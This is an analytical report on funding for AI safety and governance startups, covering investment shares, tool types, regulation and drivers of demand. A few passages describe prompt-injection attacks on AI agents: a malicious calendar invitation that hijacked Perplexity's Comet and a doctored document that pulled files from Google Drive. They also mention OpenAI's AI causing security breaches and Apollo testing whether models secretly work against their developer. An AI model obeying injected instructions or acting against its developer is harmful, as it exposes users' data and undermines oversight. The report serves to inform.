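The objection is also stronger for some products than for others. Software that manages agents' permissions is cheap to copy, but researchers who study the inside of a large model have to run that model themselves, often many times. Testing can also take a lot of labour. Gray Swan uses a network of 15,000 hackers to look for weaknesses in frontier models, according to a Forbes report that New Market Pitch cites. A small budget may well limit how much of this work gets done.

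The present level may be enough for permission software, because a handful of companies could each serve the whole market. Checking this would require data on how many businesses running AI agents have working controls, including controls bought from large security companies, and the funding figures don't include that.

### Is safety funding keeping up?

Safety companies raised about 70 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, while private investment in AI grew by 127.5 per cent. Safety funding therefore fell from 0.24 per cent to 0.18 per cent of Stanford HAI's total for private AI investment.

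Safety companies also fell behind in the number of rounds, which a few giant AI deals can't explain. Their total rose from 20 to 25, or 25 per cent, while the number of AI investments rose by 56 per cent. Among rounds below $50 million, the safety total rose from 19 to 20, while the number of AI investments rose by 51 per cent.

To match the growth in AI investment, safety companies would have had to raise $839 million in 2025, or $213 million more than New Market Pitch counted. Including the missing Goodfire round would close less than a quarter of that gap. Safety funding probably grew more slowly than AI investment in 2025, unless New Market Pitch missed far more money that year than the year before.

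Safety companies raised more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the fourfold rise that New Market Pitch reports depends on stopping at the end of April. A fairer comparison runs to the end of May and adds three rounds that appear in New Market Pitch's ranking but not in its table: Goodfire's $50 million from 2025, and Braintrust's $80 million and Gray Swan's $40 million from 2026. Counted this way, safety companies raised about $265 million from January to May 2025 and $559 million in the same months of 2026, or 2.1 times as much. Without LMArena, which raised money in both periods, the multiple is 2.5.

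AI companies raised 2.8 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, according to the CB Insights data in Коммерсантъ. Safety funding therefore appears to have grown more slowly than AI funding overall, although this compares five months of safety funding with nine months of AI funding.

But much of the AI growth came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together raised $227 billion in those nine months, leaving $268.5 billion for everyone else. The total for the same months of 2025 works out at about $177 billion, or $124 billion without OpenAI's $40 billion and Anthropic's $13 billion. The rest of the AI industry therefore raised about 2.2 times as much as a year earlier, and safety companies roughly kept pace with it. Safety companies may have done better on the number of rounds, which rose from 8 to 11 between the two five-month periods, while the number of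 AI deals fell by 21 per cent over the nine months. But with so few rounds, a difference of three could easily be chance.

Quarterly data show that one year's growth rate is unreliable. In the third quarter of 2025, safety companies raised $344 million, more than half of their total for the year. That was 0.77 per cent of the roughly $45 billion that Crunchbase counted for AI. In the first quarter of 2026, they raised $432 million, about 25 per cent more, but their share fell to 0.18 per cent because AI companies raised $242 billion. Without OpenAI's $122 billion round, the share for that quarter would have been about twice as high.

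Revisions to the AI totals add to the uncertainty. Reuters first reported that AI companies received about 46 per cent of venture funding in the third quarter of 2025, but later figures in International Business Times imply 50 per cent. That four-point difference is several times what safety companies raise in a year.

### Is the share too small?

If the share fell for years while the lists stayed consistent, it would be a worrying sign that investment in safety was not responding to the growth of AI. But the share can also fall when safety work continues under a different owner. In 2025, the security company Check Point bought Lakera, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. The two startups had raised $80 million in 2024, more than a fifth of the safety funding New Market Pitch counted that year. They no longer need venture rounds, so they drop out of the figures even if their new owners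 spend more on the same products.

The need for safety work does not grow in proportion to AI investment. A developer that builds a second data centre to serve more customers with the same model may double its costs without creating a new kind of danger, so spending a smaller share on safety might be harmless. A cheap change that lets the same model act on its own inside a company's systems could create several new kinds of danger, and even a larger share might not be enough to address them.

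A fixed target would have the same problem. If governments or investors had aimed to put 1 per cent of private AI investment into independent safety companies in 2025, the target would have been $3.4 billion, more than five times what those companies raised. Whether that money would have made AI much safer depends on how many capable teams were ready to use it, and on whether they would have worked on serious risks or on improving paperwork.

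## Which risks do the funded tools address?

The largest share of the money for AI governance tools goes to software that stops AI agents from damaging the company that uses them. Investors also back a few companies that test frontier models for dangerous uses or study how the models work inside, which could protect people other than their customers. No company on New Market Pitch's governance list works on job losses or on people's dependence on AI.

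### The money by type of tool

New Market Pitch sorts the 25 rounds on its June 2026 governance list into five types.

| Type of tool | Rounds | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement | 7 | $215.0 million | 44.9% |
| Governance platforms (inventories, risk scoring, oversight of staff use) | 6 | $100.5 million | 21.0% |
| Compliance tools | 5 | $86.1 million | 18.0% |
| Evidence tools (red-teaming and other tests) | 5 | $46.2 million | 9.6% |
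| Assurance services | 2 | $31.2 million | 6.5% |

Policy enforcement tools, mostly for runtime enforcement, received 44.9 per cent of the money from 28 per cent of the rounds, and New Market Pitch concludes that investors pay a premium for tools that can intervene. The whole premium comes from two rounds, $100 million for Noma Security and $58 million for WitnessAI. The other five enforcement rounds averaged $11.4 million, less than the $14.7 million average for the 18 rounds that funded other types of tool.

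Investors have since made more large investments in tools for controlling agents. Arcade.dev, whose software decides what an agent may access, raised $60 million in June 2026, according to New Market Pitch. Globes' *Neo Security raises $100m to secure AI agents* (2026) reports a round in July, and SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) reports one in August. Orbach's *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (2026) reports a smaller round in November for Dante Security, which traces each agent's actions to the employee responsible for it. None of these four rounds is on the June list. They total $295 million, more than the list's seven enforcement rounds combined. Neo also helps security teams keep track of other software, so part of its funding may not be for AI governance.

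The 18 per cent share for compliance tools is probably too high. Going by the descriptions on the list, Delve, Zania and Complyance use AI to do a company's general compliance work, such as collecting evidence for an audit, which does not make any AI system safer. The three raised $70 million of the $86.1 million counted under compliance tools. Without them, policy enforcement's share of the total rises to 53 per cent.

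Both assurance rounds were fairly small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised $15 million, and Aveni, which checks how AI agents treat customers of financial firms, raised $16.2 million. No company on the list sells standalone audit software because, according to New Market Pitch, other products have absorbed the auditing functions. A business can find real faults by auditing its own AI with its own software, but outsiders have less reason to trust the result than that of an independent check.

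On the wider safety list, evaluation companies raised about $153 million in early 2026, interpretability $150 million, monitoring $88 million, risk platforms $41 million and red-teaming $7 million, according to New Market Pitch. Standalone guardrail companies, which sell filters for a model's inputs and outputs, raised nothing. They had raised $51 million in 2024 and $21 million in 2025, before larger products began to include the same filters.

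Two rounds, LMArena's and Goodfire's, account for most of this money. LMArena, which ranks models by popularity, received all but about $3 million of the evaluation funding. Excluding LMArena, just over half of the safety total went to interpretability, all of it to Goodfire. If Goodfire had raised this money six months earlier, interpretability would have received nothing in early 2026.

The labels also vary between lists. WitnessAI counts as policy enforcement on the governance list and as monitoring on the safety list. Paladin Capital Group's much larger figure for 2025 doesn't help determine the split, because the firm puts model security, alignment and the building of safer models into a single category.

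Compliance is more prominent in Europe, although the sums are small. Red River West's *AI Safety & governance top10* (2026) covers ten European startups that the investment firm's algorithm picked for their momentum. Five of them mainly sell governance or compliance products. The ten had raised about €8 million each on average, compared with €45 million for the energy startups in the previous month's ranking. One company, Billions Network, had raised €30 million to build a way to verify people and AI agents; the other nine averaged under €6 million.

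### What four kinds of company sell

Noma Security sells software that finds the AI systems and agents a business runs, looks for weaknesses in them, and restricts what they do. It sells to corporate security teams. Its customers are in financial services, life sciences and technology, according to MSSP Alert's *Noma Raises $100M to Expand AI Agent Security Platform*. Evolution Equity Partners led a $100 million round that brought Noma's total funding to $132 million in less than two years, according to CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities*.

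Zenity competes with Noma and has given more detail about the attacks it wants to stop. Its software identifies a company's agents and what each is for, then allows, changes or blocks an action before the agent carries it out, according to *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), the company's announcement on the website of Intel Capital, one of its investors. Zenity's researchers showed that a malicious calendar invitation could take over Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and open an unlocked password vault. They also showed that a doctored document uploaded to ChatGPT could extract confidential files from a connected Google Drive.

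In both cases the first victim is the company whose passwords or files the attacker steals. But if the files are a hospital's patient records, the patients may suffer more than the hospital. They would benefit from Zenity's software without having bought it.

Goodfire sells an interpretability platform that lets customers examine what happens inside a model, change specific behaviours and watch for problems once the model is in use. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's February 2026 announcement of its $150 million round, names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. It also reports that Goodfire halved the rate at which one language model made things up. Anthropic was among the investors in the previous round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

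Interpretability could reduce some of the gravest risks, because a model that hides its aims may still leave traces of them in its internal calculations. But Goodfire's money also funds its other main business, scientific discovery. The company has used its tools on a biological model to find possible new markers of Alzheimer's disease. This work may prove very valuable, but it is not AI safety work. Goodfire does not publish how it divides its spending between the two.

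Gray Swan tests models and agents by attacking them. Before releasing a model, a developer might ask Gray Swan to check whether users can get the model to explain how to make a weapon, or whether a hidden instruction can take over an agent. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, and the company says every major frontier developer uses its platform, according to New Market Pitch. The developer pays for the testing and gets a more reliable product, but most of the people a misused model could hurt have no dealings with the developer.

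Alinia, a Spanish company, sells compliance tools that act on the AI system itself. Its software checks a model's answers before the user sees them and blocks fabrications and breaches of company policy or the law, according to Red River West. For instance, if a bank's chatbot is about to recommend an unsuitable investment, Alinia's software could stop the message, protecting the customer's savings and sparing the bank a fine. New Market Pitch lists a $7.5 million seed round for the company in December 2025, less than a tenth of Noma's.

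### The tools beside the risks

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to an agreed list of risks from advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and identify eight specific risks within these categories. The first eight rows of this table compare the funded tools with those eight risks.

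| Risk | Funded tools | Likely payer | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use: scams, fraud, blackmail, fake intimate images | Deepfake and voice-fraud detection, content moderation | Banks, call centres, online platforms | Banks and their customers, people in the images |
| Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Deepfake detection, in part | No obvious payer | The public |
| Malicious use: cyberattacks | Tests of whether models help attackers (Irregular, Gray Swan) | Frontier developers | Anyone an attacker targets |
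| Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons | Tests of developers' safeguards (Gray Swan) | Frontier developers | The public |
| Malfunction: unreliable answers and actions | Agent security, monitoring, evaluation, answer checks (Noma, Zenity, Alinia) | Businesses that use AI | Those businesses, their customers, people whose data they hold |
| Malfunction: loss of control | Interpretability (Goodfire) | Frontier developers | Potentially everyone |
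| Systemic: effects on jobs | None on the governance list | None | Workers, especially new ones |
| Systemic: loss of human autonomy | None on the governance list | None | Users of AI |
| Outside the 2026 list: unfair treatment | Governance platforms and assurance for health care, finance and government | Hospitals, banks, public bodies | Patients, applicants, citizens |

The table includes the last row because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, while the first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Several of the smaller governance companies work on problems that the first eight rows leave out, such as an AI agent unfairly rejecting a loan applicant because of a postcode.

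Agent security is the hardest product to classify by risk. Bengio and colleagues' account of cyberattacks mainly describes criminals and state-linked groups who use AI to find flaws in software and write malicious code. Noma and Zenity instead address attacks that turn a company's own AI against it. The table lists their products under malfunctions because they also stop agents that go wrong without an attacker, but a separate row for attacks on AI systems would be just as defensible. Since agent security is the largest category of governance money, this choice determines whether most of that money counts as going to malfunctions or to security.

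The governance list exaggerates the neglect of severe risks because it leaves out Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan, the companies in the table that come closest to addressing loss of control and the misuse of frontier models. Those three raised $320 million in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The seven enforcement rounds on the list and the four later rounds for agent control total $510 million. Investors therefore put about $1.60 into protecting businesses from their own agents for every dollar that went to companies that examine frontier models. If only half of Goodfire's money pays for safety work, the figure rises to about $2.30.

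Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on how serious each risk is. Bengio and colleagues do not rank the risks, but they describe how strong the evidence is. Criminal content and attackers' use of AI are well documented, although there is little good data on how common the criminal content is. On biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. The evidence on loss of control was thinner, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 were not yet capable of causing it. An investor who goes by documented harm would first fund tools against fraud and cyberattacks, while one more concerned about the worst possible outcome would want far more money to go to the tests that only a handful of developers buy.

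The two empty rows are not necessarily a failure of venture capital. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs such as writing. It is hard to think of software an employer could buy to fix this. Retraining and research might help, but neither is a typical venture investment.

Tools that address risks to autonomy may be harder to sell. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and spend less time with other people. A company could test whether a particular app has this effect, but the most likely customer is the app's maker, which might not want to know.

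### Whose harm do buyers pay to prevent?

A common explanation for this pattern is that investors fund tools that prevent harms to the customer rather than to others. Some products fit this explanation well. For example, Skyld, a French company in Red River West's ranking, protects AI models on phones and other devices from being copied. If its software fails, the model's owner loses money and hardly anyone else is worse off.

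Judging by the one-line descriptions on the governance list, four companies make tools for settings where the people most at risk are outside the organisation that buys them: ALIGNMT AI in health care, Darwin AI in government, Aveni in financial services, and Alinia. They raised $45.2 million, or 9.4 per cent of the total. Including all five rounds for evidence tools, on the grounds that tests for harmful behaviour also protect users, raises the share to 19 per cent. Most of the remaining money went to tools that protect the buyer's data, systems or compliance record. This sorting is rough, and someone else could easily classify several of the companies differently.

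Deepfake detection is better evidence, because the same technology can protect very different people. A detector that recognises a cloned voice could help a bank catch a fraudster, a voter check a recording of a candidate, or a teenager prove that an intimate video is fake. Investors have mostly funded detection for customers like the bank. Pindrop, which sells voice checks to banks and call centres, has passed $100 million in yearly subscription revenue, according to New Market Pitch. GetReal Security raised $17.5 million from investors including the venture arm of Capital One, an American bank. A teenager has no budget for detection software, but one large retailer receives more than 1,000 AI-generated calls a day and can work out what the problem costs and what a solution is worth.

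Some funded tools also protect people other than the buyer. Cinder, which New Market Pitch ranks among the stronger safety startups, works to stop AI-generated abuse, whose victims are usually private individuals. Online platforms have their own reasons to pay for such a product, because it also protects their reputation and their position with regulators.

Agent security is similar. A business buys it to protect itself, but a stolen database usually contains other people's details. Because funded tools can protect more than the customer, a weaker version of the explanation fits the evidence better: investors fund a tool when the buyer would suffer enough of the harm to pay for preventing it, and other people benefit if the same harm would have reached them too. The bank's applicants are well protected against a data leak, which would cost the bank a lot, but poorly protected against an unfair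 refusal, which might cost it almost nothing.

Goodfire is the most important test of this weaker version. Loss of control could harm everyone, and a developer would suffer only a tiny part of the damage, yet developers do want help with the problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A security breach is far less serious than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. But both involve a system doing what its developer did not intend, and OpenAI had its own immediate reason to find out why.

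Goodfire is also one of the four outside assessors in a programme OpenAI announced in November 2026 to examine its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

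Apollo Research, another of the assessors, has a task that more clearly benefits outsiders. Six of its staff will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Goodfire's work could also make the models safer for everyone, but the public will depend more on OpenAI's researchers to act on its findings.

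## Do laws, incidents or customers create the demand for governance tools?

Companies' growing use of AI agents is the best-supported explanation for recent investment in governance tools. Privacy law helped create a large software market after 2016. AI law may do the same, but the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply until December 2027. The evidence that incidents drive funding is weak, apart from a few cases where a company sought help after its own AI caused trouble.

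These drivers overlap. A bank that buys software to stop an AI agent from leaking payslips is protecting itself, but it also fears a fine under privacy law, and it may have acted after reading about a leak elsewhere.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

Most of the AI Act duties that call for software apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review (2026), so the bank's loan agent counts as high-risk. The bank could use a risk register to meet the duty to manage risks, evaluation software to find bias that came from the data, monitoring tools to keep the required logs, and runtime enforcement to let a person overrule the agent.

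The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), six days before the duties would have started. The dates in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | What a company might buy |
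|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | An inventory, to find banned uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Evaluation and red-teaming |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with AI | Little beyond a notice and an inventory |
| 2 December 2026 | Extra bans from the Omnibus; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | Content-marking software |
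| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | Risk registers, bias tests, logging, monitoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | The same, plus certification |

The AI Act duties that were not delayed are cheap for most companies to meet. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported in June that banks were glad of the extra time, but that from August they would still have to tell customers when they were using a chatbot, which may take only a line of text on the screen.

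The postponed duties cost more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems would each incur €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs. A bank with ten such systems would spend €238,500 to €404,000, only part of it on software.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a high-risk system meets the EU's harmonised standards, regulators presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. In the meantime, a compliance startup could sell the bank a list of controls but could not promise that the list would satisfy the law.

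### Did the delay reduce demand?

The delay gave companies a reason to put off buying compliance software, but showing that they did so is much harder. The most suggestive figures are two forecasts from the research firm Gartner. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast that organisations would spend $492 million on AI governance in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for governance platforms that year, 44 per cent less.

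The postponement became law between the two forecasts, but Gartner does not blame it for the drop, which may partly reflect a change in categories. In February, Gartner's description of governance platforms included enforcing policy while an AI system runs. In August, it listed "AI usage control" and "AI gateways" as separate markets, worth $433 million and $251 million, and some of the spending may have moved there. Gartner also still expected spending on governance platforms to grow by 77 per cent in 2026, which suggests that the postponement had not removed the main source of demand.

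Recent funding rounds don't settle the question either. Neo Security's and Zenity's large rounds in July and August show that investors still wanted to fund agent security. But neither company depends on the AI Act's high-risk duties for its sales, and both probably began negotiating their rounds before the delay became law.

### American rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* (2026). It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That might lead a handful of developers to buy more testing, but it gives an ordinary bank no reason to buy anything. Narrower rules can create demand more directly. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit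 every year.

The federal risk framework that companies most often follow comes from NIST, the government's standards institute, and is voluntary. Enforcement has added little pressure. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) complained in September that the Trump administration had not opened an investigation into security incidents caused by AI agents. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the industry, but if the complaint is right, fear of federal action can't explain much of the money that went into agent security this year.

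### What privacy law did to funding

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent. Like the AI Act, it combined heavy fines with duties that software can help meet, and it gave companies time to prepare. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018.

IAPP (2018) listed 44 privacy software vendors in its first report on the market, in 2017, and 122 a year later. IAPP's *Privacy Tech Vendor Report* (2022) listed 364. Jedidiah Bracy of IAPP recalled in AdExchanger's *The Privacy Tech Vendor Landscape Exploded In 2021* (2021) that the growth became noticeable in the two years before enforcement began. IAPP started counting only after the EU had adopted the law, so there is no earlier trend to compare. Some of the "new" vendors were probably older companies that IAPP had not yet found, but better searching is unlikely to account for an eightfold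 rise.

Large venture rounds came later. OneTrust, which sells privacy compliance software, opened in 2016 and took no outside investment until July 2019, when it raised $200 million at a $1.3 billion valuation, according to VentureBeat's *OneTrust raises $200 million at $1.3 billion valuation* (2019). Seven months later, OneTrust (2020) announced that it had raised another $210 million and had more than 5,000 customers. The two rounds total $410 million, not far below the $479 million that New Market Pitch counted for all AI governance companies over eleven months. An enforceable law can evidently support far more investment in compliance software than AI governance companies have received so far.

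A California privacy law also contributed to the demand, alongside the GDPR. The law was due to take effect in January 2020, and OneTrust (2019) named it, not the GDPR, in the headline of its first funding announcement. Bloomberg Law (2019) described investors as betting that companies would keep needing help with both laws.

Investors' enthusiasm for OneTrust faded even though the GDPR remained in force. The company cut about 950 jobs, a quarter of its staff, in June 2022, and its chief executive blamed a shift in capital markets, according to IAPP's *OneTrust board changes ready it for last phase as a private company* (2023). CyberMaterial's *OneTrust raises $150M from Al Gore's firm* (2023) reports that OneTrust's valuation fell from $5.3 billion in April 2021 to $4.5 billion in July 2023.

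OneTrust's first round came 39 months after the EU adopted the GDPR. If investors in AI compliance took as long, they would invest in late 2027, close to the new deadline. One company is a poor basis for a forecast, but the delay suggests that the lack of a boom in compliance funding in 2026 is only weak evidence against the view that laws create demand.

### The cost to regulated startups

The GDPR also seems to have reduced investment in the companies it regulated. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change somewhere that did not get the new law:

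effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

For example, if monthly deals fell from 100 to 95 in the EU and rose from 100 to 115 in the United States, the estimated effect of the law would be a loss of 20 deals a month, even though European deals fell by only 5. The method assumes that without the law, deals in both places would have followed the same trend.

The 2018 paper covered 21,726 deals between July 2017 and September 2018. After GDPR enforcement began, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The three economists later extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019. In the longer data, monthly deals fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was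 about 31 per cent for companies that rely heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals.

The economists found a similar gap when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so an unrelated boom in American startups is less likely to explain the result.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent relative to deals in American startups. The 13 per cent fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, presumably because the local partner understood the rules better.

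These studies cover startups that had to comply with the GDPR, not companies like OneTrust that helped others comply. If the AI Act had a similar effect, it could raise the governance share of European AI funding by shrinking investment in everything else, even if no more safety work were done.

The most useful finding for the AI Act is that the GDPR's effects were much smaller after the EU adopted it than after enforcement began, according to the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. Investors in regulated startups mostly reacted once the duties were enforced, so moving a deadline should matter to them. Sellers of compliance software have to win customers earlier, while companies are still preparing, and a sixteen-month delay lets those customers put off buying.

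### Incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Funding for safety companies also rose over the same period, by about 70 per cent if LMArena, which ranks models by popularity, is included and by 43 per cent if it is not. Whether funding grew faster than incidents therefore depends on whether that one company is counted.

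Two years of data cannot show whether incidents drive funding. They give only one change in each series, and almost everything connected with AI grew in 2025. Wider use of AI could have caused more incidents and attracted more investment without either affecting the other. Evidence of cause would need data from many periods, with funding rising after periods with many incidents and staying flat after periods with few.

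Incident counts also depend on what people report. Human editors review each submission to the database, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of cyberattacks that used AI, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, but it can include only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up.

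Disclosure can quickly raise the number of known incidents even when AI agents have not become more dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI mentioned dozens of incidents involving its agents. Within days, according to Marcus, the news site Axios reported tens of thousands at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most had caused no known harm.

Harms that build up gradually may not appear in the database at all. For example, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of cases in the database, cannot capture the loss of jobs across many workplaces.

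Publicised incidents often have little to do with the funded products, which is a better reason to doubt that incidents drive funding. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include the chatbot Grok praising Hitler, scammers using deepfakes of a Chinese actor to deceive fans, and fake copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website. Software that stops a bank's AI agent from misusing customer accounts, for example, would not have prevented any of these.

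The share of likely buyers reporting incidents did not rise either. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. More frequent incidents might lead these organisations to buy more governance tools, but they are a small part of the market.

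The strongest evidence that incidents create demand for governance tools is OpenAI's talks with Goodfire after OpenAI's own AI caused security breaches, because OpenAI both needed an explanation and could pay for one.

### What customers say and what they spend

The Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey also asked which rules shape companies' responsible AI practices. The GDPR came first, at 60 per cent, while 36 per cent named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33 per cent named NIST's framework. Twelve per cent named no regulatory influence, down from 17 per cent a year earlier.

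Law therefore influences most of these companies, but an eight-year-old privacy law influences more of them than either AI standard does. Both standards are voluntary, and many companies probably follow them because clients ask about them. None of this shows how many companies bought a governance tool as a result, since a governance practice can be as simple as a new approval form.

In the survey, lack of knowledge was an obstacle for 59 per cent of respondents, budgets for 48 per cent and regulatory uncertainty for 41 per cent. Postponing the AI Act may have hurt sellers of compliance tools by removing a deadline and leaving customers unsure of the rules for longer.

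A 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organisations found that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance. Vendors can use this figure to sell platforms, but the platforms may not explain the difference, because organisations that already take governance seriously are more likely to buy one.

Gartner's forecasts give a better idea of where the money goes, though they are predictions by a firm that sells advice to both buyers and vendors. Its August forecast covers the whole market for securing AI:

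| Type of product | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million | 70.9% |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | 67.5% |
| Total | $2,835 million | $4,783 million | 68.7% |

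Governance platforms, the products closest to legal compliance, make up about a tenth of the 2026 total. Gartner expects them to grow at nearly the same rate as the other categories. If laws were the main source of demand, governance platforms and security products should grow at more different rates, especially after a postponement. The similar rates suggest a shared cause, such as companies using more AI, although they may also reflect how analysts build forecasts.

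Customers appear to spend proportionally far more on protection than investors do. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. The market for securing AI equals 4.4 per cent of that sum, whereas safety companies received 0.18 per cent of private AI investment in 2025. The comparison is loose, because much AI investment pays for computing power that customers will rent later. The gap also reflects which companies make the sales. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, while many startups compete in application security and usage control. Venture figures therefore probably understate the demand that law creates.

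Some of the demand has little to do with law or safety. A Gartner analyst quoted in ICT Business' *AI platforms and models market set to grow 63 percent in 2026* (2026) expects buyers to choose platforms that control costs as well as enforce policy and monitor performance. For example, a gateway that sends simple questions to a cheaper model can save a company more than the gateway's price, even if it hasn't blocked anything dangerous.

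### The spread of agents

Agents offer a simpler explanation for where the money went in 2026. When a bank's chatbot makes a mistake, an employee may notice before it causes harm, but an agent may already have acted on the mistake by sending a letter or opening an account. The bank bears some of the loss immediately, so it has a reason to buy controls without waiting for a regulator to act or for a scandal elsewhere.

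The shift in investment from standalone chatbot filters to agent controls fits this account, although it happened partly because larger products absorbed the filters. The AI Act has no separate rules for agents, so it is unlikely to have caused the shift.

Sellers and analysts also attribute demand to AI agents or to AI use more generally. In February, OneTrust (2026), which owes its early growth to privacy law, attributed strong demand to the growing adoption of AI. In August, Gartner said that autonomous AI was creating weaknesses that traditional monitoring cannot reach, and predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents would exploit prompt injection or poor access controls. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and a startup can rename an old monitoring product "agent security" without changing much of it.

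AI agents explain which safety products investors funded better than they explain the total amount invested. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, funding for the AI industry grew about as fast as funding for safety companies between 2025 and 2026. General enthusiasm for AI could therefore have produced the same rise in safety funding without any interest in agents.

### How to separate the drivers

The AI Act's postponement lets researchers run a natural experiment, comparing European companies that use agents for hiring or lending with European companies that use similar agents for customer service, which the Act does not usually treat as high-risk. Both groups face the same attacks and read the same news, but the deadline moved only for the first group. If only that group cuts back on compliance software, it had been buying the software because of the law.

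The comparison would have to begin well before July 2026, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and a careful buyer could have stopped spending then.

Researchers would also need sales records, because funding rounds are too rare to show a change reliably. New Market Pitch's June list has five rounds for compliance tools in eleven months. If the underlying rate stayed the same, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer in another eleven months. Even a halving of funding for compliance companies after the delay would therefore prove very little.

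Sales records could also test whether incidents create demand. If publicity about attacks drives demand, companies whose staff use Perplexity's Comet browser should have bought more agent security than companies whose staff use other browsers in the weeks after Zenity published its attack on Comet.

Researchers could test whether AI agents create demand for governance tools by comparing companies that adopt agents at different times. For example, one bank might launch its loan agent in March and buy controls that month, while a rival does both in October. If hundreds of companies followed that pattern, a new law or a single publicized incident would be a poor explanation, because either would have reached all of them at once.

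## Can governance tool companies earn the returns venture funds need?

Most governance tool companies will probably sell for too little to add much to a large venture fund's returns, though many could earn a small fund a good return. Since 2024, security vendors, AI developers and other software companies have bought or agreed to buy at least fifteen startups that test, monitor or protect AI systems. The known and estimated prices range from about $105 million to $634.5 million. A $500 million fund would usually need a sale several times larger than these to earn back the whole fund from one company.

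### Why a large fund needs a very large sale

Suppose a $500 million fund owns 15 per cent of a governance company when a security vendor buys it for $300 million. The fund receives:

15% × $300 million = $45 million

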